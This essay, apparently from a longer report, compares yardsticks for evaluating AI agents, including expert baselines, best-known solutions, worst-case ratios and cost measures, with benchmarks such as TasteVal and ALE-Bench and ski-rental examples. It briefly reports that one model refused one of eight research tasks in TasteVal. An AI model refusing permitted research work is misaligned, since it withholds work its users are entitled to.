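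The standard uses only the rewards the agent receives, whereas regret also depends on the rewards of options the agent rejected. This matters when those rewards depend on the agent's choice. Suppose one option pays 50 cents, and a second pays $1 if the agent's program chooses the first and nothing otherwise. An agent that always takes the first option earns 50 cents a round, but its regret is also 50 cents a round because the second option would have paid $1. If it alternates between the two, its regret and its earnings both fall to 25 cents a round. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to take the 50 cents almost every time. An agent could achieve low regret here by choosing at random in a way nobody can predict, but Oesterheld and colleagues find it implausible that rationality should require this.

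In games, the standard permits many outcomes. Two such agents can learn to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma or learn other patterns of play, as long as each gets at least what it could secure against the worst opponent. Oesterheld and colleagues also point out that the standard requires reasonable behavior only in the limit, so an agent needn't bet well on π at the start. It could waste its first million decisions and still meet the standard. By contrast, Hedge's bound on regret holds after 100 rounds.

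To adapt the idea to a finite test, an evaluator can ask an agent for the probabilities of 1,000 mathematical statements that a computer can check. The evaluator then uses those probabilities as prices for shares that pay $1 if a statement is true, and lets 20 betting rules, chosen in advance, trade at those prices. If the agent gives 90% to every statement and only 70% are true, a rule that sells one share in each makes $200. The largest profit measures how exploitable the agent was by these rules, though a better rule might have made more. With this many bets, a profit of $15 could easily be luck.

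## Experts and best-known solutions as reference points

Evaluators of practical tasks often compare an agent with human experts or with the best solution anyone has found, using the best available performer in place of the ideal. Das recommended a similar substitute for the bounded-optimal program. A reference point set by experts or best-known solutions doesn't get easier to match when the agent is weak, unlike one built from the agent's own runs.

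### Eight research tasks and 24 experts

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well models choose experiments in AI research, where nobody knows the best possible series. They wrote eight open-ended tasks on subjects such as selecting training text and predicting human preferences. They keep these tasks secret but published a similar one that they didn't use. The task is to select the best 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages.

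The model under test describes experiments and interprets the results, but never writes the code. A separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, runs the experiments on a single H100 GPU, so the comparison largely excludes programming skill. An attempt ends after 40 hours of GPU time or 120 hours of elapsed time. The model sees its scores on one dataset, and its final result comes from another that it never sees.

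The 24 experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, NVIDIA and the University of Oxford. They used the same coding agent and had the same budgets, but could not use AI to design or interpret experiments. Each first spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the relevant field. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the reference point.

Jaffe and Sherburn's main measure is the *compute multiplier*, the processor time the expert needs to reach a given score divided by the processor time the model needs. The expert's and the model's attempts rarely end with the same score, so the calculation uses the lower of the two final scores. The attempt with the lower final score counts as taking its full 40 hours, and the other counts as taking only the hours it needed to reach that score.

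Suppose a naive solution scores 0, and the expert reaches 0.9 after 10 hours and finishes at 1.0:

| Model | Final score | Expert's hours | Model's hours | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 10 | 40 | 0.25 |
| B, which reaches 1.0 after 20 hours | 1.1 | 40 | 20 | 2 |

Model A's final score is only 10% below the expert's, but its efficiency is a quarter of the expert's because the last improvements take so long. For the same reason, a small lead in score can produce a large efficiency multiplier.

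Once a model passes the expert's final score, the expert's record is a reference for how soon the model reached that score but not for how much further it went. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare the newest models with an earlier one, Opus 5.0, and convert the result into a multiple of the experts' efficiency. If a new model were 1.5 times as efficient as Opus 5.0, and Opus 5.0 were twice as efficient as the experts, the new model would get a multiplier of 3. The conversion assumes that the ratio between Opus 5.0 and the experts is the same at every score.

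Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 20 models tested, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The interval is wide mainly because results vary greatly between tasks. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, but scoring all models on only the other seven gives it almost the same multiplier, 2.25. Its final scores were only 14% higher than the experts' on the scale where the naive solution scores 0.

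The two measures also give different rates of progress. The best models' compute multiplier has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, while their final score relative to the experts has doubled every 14.6 months.

The tasks favour quick trial and error because each has a fast and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and the scores from Opus 5.0 on four of the tasks, its multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The experts it was compared with had seen their scores, so the comparison was unfair to the model. With only four tasks, the drop could also be due to chance.

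### Contest problems with no known optimum

*ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) uses 40 problems from contests run by AtCoder, a Japanese programming site. In one, a program has two seconds of processor time per input to choose a fixed number of deliveries and plan a short route that makes each pickup before its drop-off. Entrants can't find the shortest route, so they keep improving their programs for hours or weeks.

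The benchmark ranks an agent's program among the programs that people submitted to the original contest. A formula similar to the Elo system for rating chess players converts the rank into a *performance*, usually between 0 and 3,500. AtCoder also gives each contestant an overall rating, which rewards high performances and hardly penalises low ones.

OpenAI's o4-mini, which had four hours to refine each program, ranked in the top 11.8% of people by rating but only in the top 22.3% by average performance. It reached 2,400 on 5% of problems, compared with 4% for people with similar ratings, but it reached 1,600 on only 32.5%, compared with their 56.2%. Imajuku and colleagues recommend using the average to judge AI systems, because a few very high results can inflate the rating.

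Newer agents have done much better. ALE-Agent, built by the Japanese company Sakana AI, came 21st among more than 1,000 people in a live contest in May 2025, according to the company's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems*. Sakana AI also reported that the agent won another contest against 804 people in December 2025, although its overall rating placed it only 66th among active contestants.

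In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026), an agent beat the winning human program on an ALE-Bench problem about drawing a polygon, but scored slightly below the best result from other systems based on language models. Whether the agent beat the reference point therefore depends on whether the evaluator uses the contest's results or the best known solution.

*NatureBench* (2026) compares AI agents with the best published result on each of 90 scientific tasks. The strongest agent, Claude Opus 4.7, clearly beat that result on 17.8% of the tasks and at least matched it on fewer than half, though its median result was only 0.7% short. The tasks may differ in difficulty, since beating a method that one team tried once is less impressive than beating one that hundreds of researchers have refined.

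### How the deadline can decide the winner

The evaluation organisation METR compared AI agents with 61 human experts on seven AI research tasks in *RE-Bench* (2024). With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead. With 32 hours in total, divided among several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents progressed quickly at first but gained less from extra time, so which group scored higher depended on the time limit.

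Those agents are two years old, and TasteVal shows no such reversal for the best current model. When Jaffe and Sherburn recalculated the results for shorter budgets, Opus 5.5's multiplier stayed between 2.0 and 2.4 at every budget from 10 to 40 hours. Its lead might still disappear in a project lasting months, since neither benchmark tests projects that long.

An evaluator can compare performance at many deadlines instead of choosing one. For one AtCoder contest, *When Agents Slow Down* takes the scores of leading human contestants at set times from 1 to 264 hours, and of two agents from 1 to 72 hours. It treats each pair of scores from different players as a game and calculates a rating for every player at every time. The ratings would show, for example, whether an agent was rated higher after one hour than a person was after a day.

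### Grandmasters and a chess engine of similar strength

The strongest available performer may be a poor reference point for someone with much less computing power. In *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality*, Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners (2020) therefore compared professional chess players with the chess engine Stockfish 8 limited to a search depth of 12 moves, which made it about as strong as a grandmaster. They used a version with a depth of 21, far stronger than any person, to evaluate both the players' moves and the weaker engine's.

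The strong engine measures an advantage in pawns. In one position, it estimated that Black's move lost 0.19 pawns compared with the best move it could find. If the weaker engine had chosen a move that lost 0.30, Black would have done 0.11 pawns better than the benchmark.

Strittmatter and colleagues analysed 106,391 moves from tournaments held between 2014 and 2017. On about 60% of moves, the player and the weaker engine did equally well. The rest followed a pattern:

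- Players who were ahead by more than half a pawn were 7.9 percentage points more likely to do worse than the engine than players in balanced positions.
- Players who were behind by the same margin were 3.1 points more likely to do better than the engine, and 2.5 points less likely to do worse.
- An extra hour left on the clock made a better move 3.9 points more likely and a worse one 2.5 points less likely.
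- In more complex positions, both better and worse moves were more common.

Strittmatter and colleagues also found that quicker moves compared better with the engine's, which they attribute to intuition and experience. They write that quicker moves also differed from the engine's more often, but in their regression they differed less often. Each extra minute of thought went with a 0.7 percentage point higher chance of a move better than the engine's and a 1.5 point higher chance of a worse one. Players probably think longest about the positions they find hardest, so this doesn't show that thinking made their moves worse. The researchers adjust for complexity, but they measure it by how long the engine took, which may not match what people find difficult.

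Nobody has shown that the weaker engine is the best program a human brain could run, so a player who beats it may still be far from bounded-optimal. We also learn little from the average difference between the players and the engine, because the researchers matched the engine's strength to the players'. The pattern of differences is more useful because it shows when people do relatively well or badly.

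The chess engine used as the judge scores each move as if the opponent will always find the best reply, but a human opponent may not. A player who is winning may sensibly give up a fifth of a pawn for a simpler position with less risk of a blunder. The engine marks that move down even if it makes a win more likely.

### Old scores and a moving record

When someone beats the best known performance, scores measured against the old record are no longer comparable with scores measured against the new one. Suppose the best known delivery route in 2024 was 100 km and an agent found one of 110 km, a gap of 10%. By 2026 the best known route is 95 km, and a new agent finds one of 104 km, a gap of 9.5%. The published gaps make the new agent look hardly better than the old one, although its route is 6 km shorter. Measured against the 95 km route, the old agent's gap is 15.8%.

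Evaluators can prevent this by publishing the raw results, so that anyone can recalculate the gaps. They can also freeze the reference point, as ALE-Bench does with contest results and TasteVal does with its experts and older models. A frozen reference point keeps scores comparable but becomes less informative once most agents have passed it.

Recruiting more experts also raises the reference point. If experts' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100, the best score among three experts averages 75, and the best among ten averages about 91. An agent that scores 80 would be above the first average but below the second. TasteVal compares a model's typical run with the best of a few experts. This is a harder test than comparing it with the average expert, but a larger group might have set a higher standard.

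### How much better could anyone do?

Beating every rival doesn't show how much room for improvement is left. The 95 km route might be the shortest possible, or there might be one of 60 km. To find out, an evaluator needs a limit that doesn't come from the rivals, like the one semidefinite programming gives for Max-Cut. If someone proves that no route is shorter than 90 km, the 95 km route is at most 5.6% longer than the best. Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks on which the best achievable score is far above the experts', so a multiplier of 2.3 can still leave a lot of room for improvement.

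Experts who learned from the same books and papers may also overlook the same approach. In the contest that ALE-Agent won, entrants planned a factory in which some machines make apples and others make more machines. The organisers expected programs to choose an overall plan and then refine its details. ALE-Agent's program also rebuilt large parts of the plan at once, and it beat the intended solution. Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, had expected it to be difficult for language models. An evaluator who treated the intended solution as the best possible would have set the limit too low. However, the human runner-up also made large changes, so people could find this approach too.

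A shared blind spot does more damage when experts' opinions are the answer key. TASTE, a benchmark from Anthropic, has 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and scores a model by how often it picks the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. Anthropic estimates that a human researcher would agree with the key 77% of the time. If the researchers were wrong about ten of the pairs, a model that judged every pair correctly would score 89%, while one that always agreed with the researchers, even when they were wrong, would score 100%. TasteVal avoids this problem because it scores what the experiments achieve.

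The people and models in TasteVal may all have missed better approaches. Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model classify the experts' submissions and 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. It classified none of them as having a major component that was new to the research literature.

### Putting human and machine costs on one scale

An evaluator also has to decide what counts as an equal budget. TasteVal equalizes processor time for experiments but doesn't count the model's own thinking. When the researchers made Opus 5.0 think more between experiments, it appeared 1.38 times as efficient, but the total cost rose by 53% and the gain could be due to chance.

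A comparison at equal cost would favour the models much more. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including the coding agent and the processor, while an expert's attempt cost $9,123, including a salary of $119 an hour. For the price of one expert attempt, a buyer could run Opus 5.5 about 32 times and keep the best result.

In the apple-machine contest, equal budgets would have favoured people. Everyone had four hours, but ALE-Agent made 4,773 calls to language models and cost about $1,300. That would pay a person $119 an hour for almost 11 hours. A contestant with 11 hours might have beaten the agent, and so might a team of three with four hours each.

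None of these exchange rates is right for every purpose. A laboratory short of processors cares most about the compute used for experiments, a small company about the cost, and someone with a deadline tonight about the time.

### The buyer's question

The main defence of these comparisons is that they don't require a theory of the ideal. A buyer has to choose among the people and programs available, which don't include an ideal agent. Suppose a delivery company spends $10,000 a week driving its current routes. An agent that costs $200 a week finds routes that would cost $9,400. The company can tell that switching would save $400 a week without knowing the shortest routes or defining rationality.

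For this purpose, the right comparison is with whoever would otherwise do the work, who is rarely the best of 24 experts. A company whose own researchers are weaker than TasteVal's best may gain more from Opus 5.5 than the multiplier indicates, though it may gain less if its projects have no quick and reliable score.

The company needs to know how far the agent's routes are from the ideal when deciding whether to keep looking. If it knew that no routes could cost less than $9,300 a week to drive, better routes could save it at most another $100, and a long search would hardly be worthwhile. If the proved lower limit were only $6,000, the agent might still be the best choice today, but the company would have a reason to keep testing others.

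## One task scored by every yardstick

A buyer who compares two agents by their weekly costs is using one yardstick, and another yardstick could favour the other agent even if everyone agreed on the facts. The ski rental problem is simple enough to show this exactly. Suppose renting skis costs $1 a day, buying them costs $10, and 80% of seasons last 4 days while 20% last 30. An agent without a forecast only has to choose which day to buy skis if the season is still going.

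### Expected cost and worst case

Kim and Fan (2026), in *Robust and Consistent Ski Rental with Distributional Advice*, give the expected cost of buying on day t. With a price of $10 it is

cost(t) = Σ p(d) × d + Σ p(d) × (t − 1 + 10),

where p(d) is the probability that the season lasts d days. The first sum covers seasons that end before day t, and the second covers the rest. Buying on day 5 costs 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 14 = $6.00.

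| Rule | Expected cost | Worst-case ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Buy on day 1 | $10.00 | 10 |
| Buy on day 5 | $6.00 | 2.8 |
| Buy on day 8 | $6.60 | 2.1 |
| Buy on day 10 | $7.00 | 1.9 |
| Never buy | $9.20 | no limit |
| Follow a perfect forecast that costs c | $5.20 + c | no limit if forecasts can be wrong |
| Optimiser fitted to five past seasons | $7.08 | no limit |
| Heuristic based on five past seasons | $6.00 | 4 |

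The ratios allow for seasons of any length. For the last two rules, they also assume the least helpful five past seasons this environment could produce.

An agent with a perfect forecast rents in short seasons and buys on the first day of long ones. It spends an average of 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = $5.20, plus the price of the forecast, and does better than buying on day 5 only if the forecast costs less than 80 cents. This is the same kind of calculation as the value of computation. Even a free forecast is worse than buying on day 5 if it is wrong more than about 9% of the time.

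The optimiser isn't given the odds. It picks the purchase day that would have cost least over five past seasons, and breaks ties by renting for longer. About a third of the time, all five seasons were short. Every purchase day after the fourth would then have cost the same, so the optimiser never buys, and its expected cost is $9.20. About two-thirds of the time it picks day 5, and very occasionally the sample contains so many long seasons that it buys on day 1. Using ten past seasons instead of five lowers its expected cost from $7.08 to $6.35.

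The heuristic buys once the current season outlasts the shortest of the five past ones. It therefore buys on day 5 unless all five were long, which happens in one of every 3,125 samples. The heuristic's lead over the optimiser is a less-is-more effect, but much of it comes from how the optimiser breaks ties. If the optimiser broke ties by buying earlier, its expected cost would be $6.23.

Using the forecast has the lowest net expected cost if the forecast costs less than 80 cents. Otherwise, buying on day 5 does. Of the two rules that learn from five seasons, the heuristic does better. Buying on day 10 has the best worst-case ratio, but over many seasons it has a regret of $1 a season compared with always buying on day 5. Buying on day 5 is also bounded-optimal for these odds on a machine that can count days but has no access to forecasts. Compared with an employee who always buys on day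 8, the day-5 agent does better and the day-10 agent does worse.

Buying on day 10 has the best ratio only among rules that make no random choices. The best random rule has an expected cost of about 1.54 times the optimum in every season, which here comes to 1.54 × $5.20, or about $7.98. Buying on day 5 with probability 0.4 and otherwise on day 10 has a ratio of 1.72 and costs $6.60 on average here, so it beats always buying on day 10 on both measures.

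### Different seasons

Now suppose that 40% of seasons last 2 days, 40% last 8 and 20% last 30:

| Rule | Seasons of 4 or 30 days | Seasons of 2, 8 or 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Best purchase day if the odds are known | $6.00 (day 5) | $7.60 (day 9) |
| Buy on day 5 | $6.00 | $9.20 |
| Buy on day 10 | $7.00 | $7.80 |
| Heuristic, five past seasons | $6.00 | $7.97 |
| Optimiser, five past seasons | $7.08 | $8.63 |
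| Perfect forecast | $5.20 + c | $6.00 + c |

The shortest of five past seasons is now usually 2 days long, so the heuristic usually buys on day 3. This wastes money whenever the season ends on day 8. The heuristic still does better than the optimiser, but both do worse than buying on day 10, which uses no data.

A rule can fail here even when it uses the correct odds. *Learning-Augmented Ski Rental with Discrete Distributions* (2025) describes an agent that buys as soon as the rent it expects to pay over the rest of the season reaches the purchase price. With seasons of 4 or 30 days, the expected rent is $9.20 on the first morning and falls until the fifth, when a season that is still running must have 26 days left. The agent buys that day, which is optimal. With the new seasons, the expected rent on the first morning is exactly $10, so the agent buys at once and pays $10 instead of the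 $7.60 it could have averaged. The paper presents this rule as minimising expected cost, but the rule compares buying now only with renting for the rest of the season, not with buying later.

A much smaller change can also be expensive. If the short seasons in the first example last 5 days instead of 4, an agent that buys on day 5 pays $14 every season. *Ski Rental with Distributional Predictions of Unknown Quality* (Cui and Dinitz, 2026) protects against such errors by having the agent calculate the best purchase day from the predicted odds and then wait about √b more days, where b is the purchase price. With a price of $10, the agent waits three more days and buys on day 8. This raises its expected cost from $6.00 to $6.60 if the odds are right, but lowers it from $14.00 to $7.40 if the short seasons last a day longer. *Beyond IID* (2022) also develops a more cautious rule for cases where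 past and future seasons differ.

### What the evaluator needs to know

To calculate net expected cost, an evaluator needs the price of everything the agent uses and the probability of each season length, not just the average length. In the first example the average is 9.2 days, so an agent that plans for an average season will never buy and will pay $9.20 on average. That is more than the $7.00 paid by an agent that knows nothing about the seasons and buys on day 10. Kim and Fan point out that an agent acting on a single predicted length will either buy immediately or never buy, so it can't choose day 5.

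An evaluator who doesn't know the probabilities can compare agents on a sample of seasons. Buying on day 5 and buying on day 10 cost the same in a short season, so only long seasons can show a difference between them. A test on five seasons would find no difference a third of the time. *Customizing ML Predictions for Online Algorithms* (2022) judges an agent partly by how many past seasons it needs to reach a stated accuracy with a stated probability.

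To compute the competitive ratio, the evaluator needs the two prices and the set of possible seasons, but no probabilities. The ratio can depend heavily on that set. If a season can last only 4 or 30 days, the ratio for buying on day 5 falls from 2.8 to 1.4, while the ratio for day 10 stays at 1.9. Buying on day 5 then wins on worst-case ratio as well as on expected cost.

### A coding agent with a monthly budget

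A coding agent often has to wait for a test to finish or for a person to approve its next step. While it waits, the company running the model can keep the processed conversation in a *cache*, which makes the next request cheaper. *Keeping the Cache Warm Pays* (2026) reports that reading text from the cache costs about a tenth of the normal price. The cache expires during a long wait unless the agent sends occasional requests. If each of these rereads the whole conversation at the cached price, nine of them cost as much as the cache saves.

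This is the ski rental problem with the length of the wait in place of the length of the season. Keeping the cache is like renting, and letting it expire and later paying the full price is like buying. A company usually has records of both waits and prices, so it can use net expected cost. *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (Mills, 2026) reports that Uber lengthened its cache time from five minutes to an hour because engineers often left sessions idle for more than five minutes. Uber says that, with the model held constant, its cost per 1,000 requests fell almost 34% from its peak. But it made several other changes over the same period, so the figure doesn't show how much the longer cache time saved.

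*Continuum* (2025) automates the choice with an optimiser much like the one in the ski example. It tries each recorded waiting time as a cut-off and picks the one with the highest expected net benefit. How long a person will take is harder to predict. *Adaptive KV Retention for LLM Agents at Human-Approval Timescales* (2026) finds that no single cut-off is best for every workload, because in some the time already spent waiting doesn't help predict how much longer the wait will be. Its system uses a sample to choose between a cut-off and keeping the cache indefinitely, and fixes that choice before the test.

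With a monthly budget, we must also ask how likely the agent is to run out of money. Uber limits each employee to $1,500 a month for each coding tool, according to Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026). The cost of a single task is hard to predict. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models, including GPT-5.2, four times on each of 500 software problems. The most expensive run typically used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, but sometimes up to 30 times as many. The models underestimated their own token use, and their predictions correlated with actual use at 0.39 at most. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found a smaller spread, of 1.34 times, when an agent repeated a task with identical instructions.

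A month's total cost is easier to predict because expensive and cheap runs partly cancel out. Suppose an employee gives an agent 300 independent tasks a month, with an average cost of $4.50 and a standard deviation of $4.50. The expected total is $1,350, and the chance of exceeding $1,500 is about 3%. One run at 30 times the average cost would add only about $130 to the total, although it would dominate a worst-case ratio. The company should score the value of the finished work minus its cost, and separately check how often the agent would exceed the budget. It shouldn't assume that more expensive runs are better, because Bai and colleagues found that accuracy usually peaked at an intermediate cost.

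### A triage assistant in one hospital

Suppose a hospital wants an assistant to decide which arriving patients a doctor should see immediately. A language-model agent detects 95% of emergencies but also flags 20% of the other patients. A short checklist detects 85% of emergencies and flags 5% of the others. The hospital's doctors judge that missing an emergency is 20 times as bad as a false alarm.

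If 5% of patients are emergencies, then for every 1,000 patients the agent misses 2.5 emergencies and raises 190 false alarms. If each missed emergency counts as 20 false alarms, the agent's total is 240. The checklist misses 7.5 emergencies and raises 47.5 false alarms, for a total of 197.5, so the checklist is better. In a hospital where 20% of patients are emergencies, the agent's total is 360 and the checklist's is 640. The agent is better whenever emergencies make up more than about 7% of patients.

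This makes ecological rationality a natural yardstick, with the hospital's own patients as the sample. The comparison should include the nurses who do the job now. The sample has to be large, because 1,000 patients at the first hospital would include only about 50 emergencies, and the agent would detect only about five more of them than the checklist would.

Even a large sample can miss rare conditions. If a condition affects one patient in 2,000, a random sample of 1,000 patients has a 61% chance of including nobody who has it. The hospital should test such conditions separately, with cases written by doctors. But it can't judge the assistant only by its worst mistake, because an assistant that flagged every patient would never miss an emergency but would be useless.

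### A purchasing agent whose suppliers adapt

A purchasing agent can't rely on past records in the same way, because its suppliers may change their behaviour once they learn how it decides. Suppose a company can rent a machine for $1 a day or buy it for $10, and the supplier can make the machine useless by ending support. A supplier that knows the agent buys on day 5 can end support that evening. The agent then pays $14 every time, although its expected cost based on the old records was $6.

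Worst-case analysis is more suitable, but the result depends on what the evaluator measures:

| Buys on | Highest cost | Most above the optimum | Highest ratio to the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | $10 | $9 | 10 |
| Day 5 | $14 | $9 | 2.8 |
| Day 10 | $19 | $9 | 1.9 |
| Day 20 | $29 | $19 | 2.9 |

An agent that buys on day 1 has the lowest maximum cost. An agent that buys on any day up to the tenth pays at most $9 more than someone who knew when support would end, so the first three rules tie on this measure. Buying on day 10 is best only by the ratio. A company with a fixed amount of cash should probably care most about the maximum cost. The ratio is more useful when purchases vary greatly in size and the company wants to keep waste in proportion to each purchase.

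The evaluator must also specify what suppliers may do. If the contract guarantees ten days of support after a purchase, the agent can buy on day 1 and never pay more than the optimum. To test a complicated agent, the evaluator can let people or other programs study its past purchases and try to exploit it, then score the agent on new rounds.

### One yardstick or several?

A buyer who has to choose one agent needs a single ranking. Supporters of a master yardstick can argue that expected net value provides one, because a buyer worried about bad cases can assign them a probability. Suppose the company in the first example thinks there is a 10% chance that short seasons will last 5 days instead of 4. Buying on day 5 then has an expected cost of 0.9 × $6.00 + 0.1 × $14.00 = $6.80. Buying on day 6 has an expected cost of 0.9 × $6.20 + 0.1 × $7.00 = $6.28, so the company should wait the extra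 day. It should do so whenever it thinks the chance is more than about 3%. With this method, the company has to state how much it is willing to pay for protection against a mistake, which two separate scores don't require.

Those who prefer several yardsticks can reply that a company needs some basis for the 10%. A company with good records can estimate it, but one whose suppliers are adapting to a new agent would be guessing, and the precise-looking result would depend on that guess.

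Computer scientists have not settled on one measure even for very simple problems. *A Comparison of Performance Measures for Online Algorithms* (Boyar, Irani and Larsen, 2008) applies five measures to a problem like sending two repair vans to calls from three towns, A, B and C. The vans start at A and C, and the *greedy* rule always sends the nearest one. If A and B are 1 km apart, C is 10 km from B, and 100 calls alternate between B and A, the van from A drives 100 km while the other stays at C. Moving the van from C to B at the start would have taken only 10 km of driving in total.

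A rule called *double coverage* moves both vans towards any call between them, so the second van gradually gets closer. In the long run, its vans travel at most twice the optimal distance, while the ratio of greedy's distance to the optimum has no upper limit. But averaged over all possible series of calls of a given length, greedy's vans travel less than those of a version of double coverage that avoids unnecessary moves. Greedy ranks first on two of the five measures and double coverage on the other three, though one of these three also shows that greedy is sometimes better.

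An evaluator can combine two measures by minimising expected cost among rules whose worst-case ratio stays below a limit. In the first ski example, with fixed purchase days and a limit of 2.5, the best choice is to buy on day 6, at an expected cost of $6.20. Kim and Fan's method instead limits how far the agent can move from the break-even day. With λ set to 0.8, the agent must buy between day 8 and day 12, so it buys on day 8. *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) also analyses average and worst-case performance together. All these methods require someone to choose how much average performance to give up for a better guarantee. Cui and Dinitz prove that, in their version of the problem, an agent that stays close to the best possible cost when its forecast is right must risk a larger loss when the forecast is badly wrong.

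With several yardsticks, developers can also choose the one that makes their product look best. The sellers of the day-5 agent, the day-10 agent and the heuristic could each truthfully claim first place. *GardenBench* (2026) says that language model providers already report the benchmarks on which their models do well and leave out others. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) warns that evaluators can choose convenient competitors as well as convenient benchmarks.

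Flexible test conditions make it easier for researchers to get the result they want. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) simulated 2,430 versions of an experiment on whether language models show anchoring, changing details such as the model, the prompt and the treatment of outliers. Some versions showed strong anchoring, some showed none and some showed the reverse. A researcher could report any of these results by choosing a version that produced it.

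One remedy is *preregistration*, or publishing the measures, test conditions and planned analysis before collecting the results. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI evaluations, records whether the evaluators published such a plan before building the test. A dishonest developer could still test many yardsticks privately and register only the best one. Vaccaro would therefore require researchers to disclose their earlier trials, which makes lying riskier but doesn't prevent it. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) makes private trials harder. Its researchers committed to datasets, settings and rules for choosing future models on 25 March 2026. They later tested six models that had not existed when they registered the plan.

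Preregistration still isn't enough if the developer chooses the yardstick. A developer whose agent always buys on day 10 knows, without any private trials, that it will have the best ratio of any rule without random choices. The yardstick should therefore be chosen by the buyer, or by an evaluator who knows how the buyer will use the agent. If the buyer's needs are uncertain, the evaluator can register several test conditions and a rule for combining the results, as Vaccaro suggests. For a ski-rental agent, the rule might be to reject any agent with a ratio above 2.5 and choose the remaining one with the lowest expected cost. If the candidates bought on days 5, 8 and 10, the day-8 agent would win, although it isn't the best on either measure alone.
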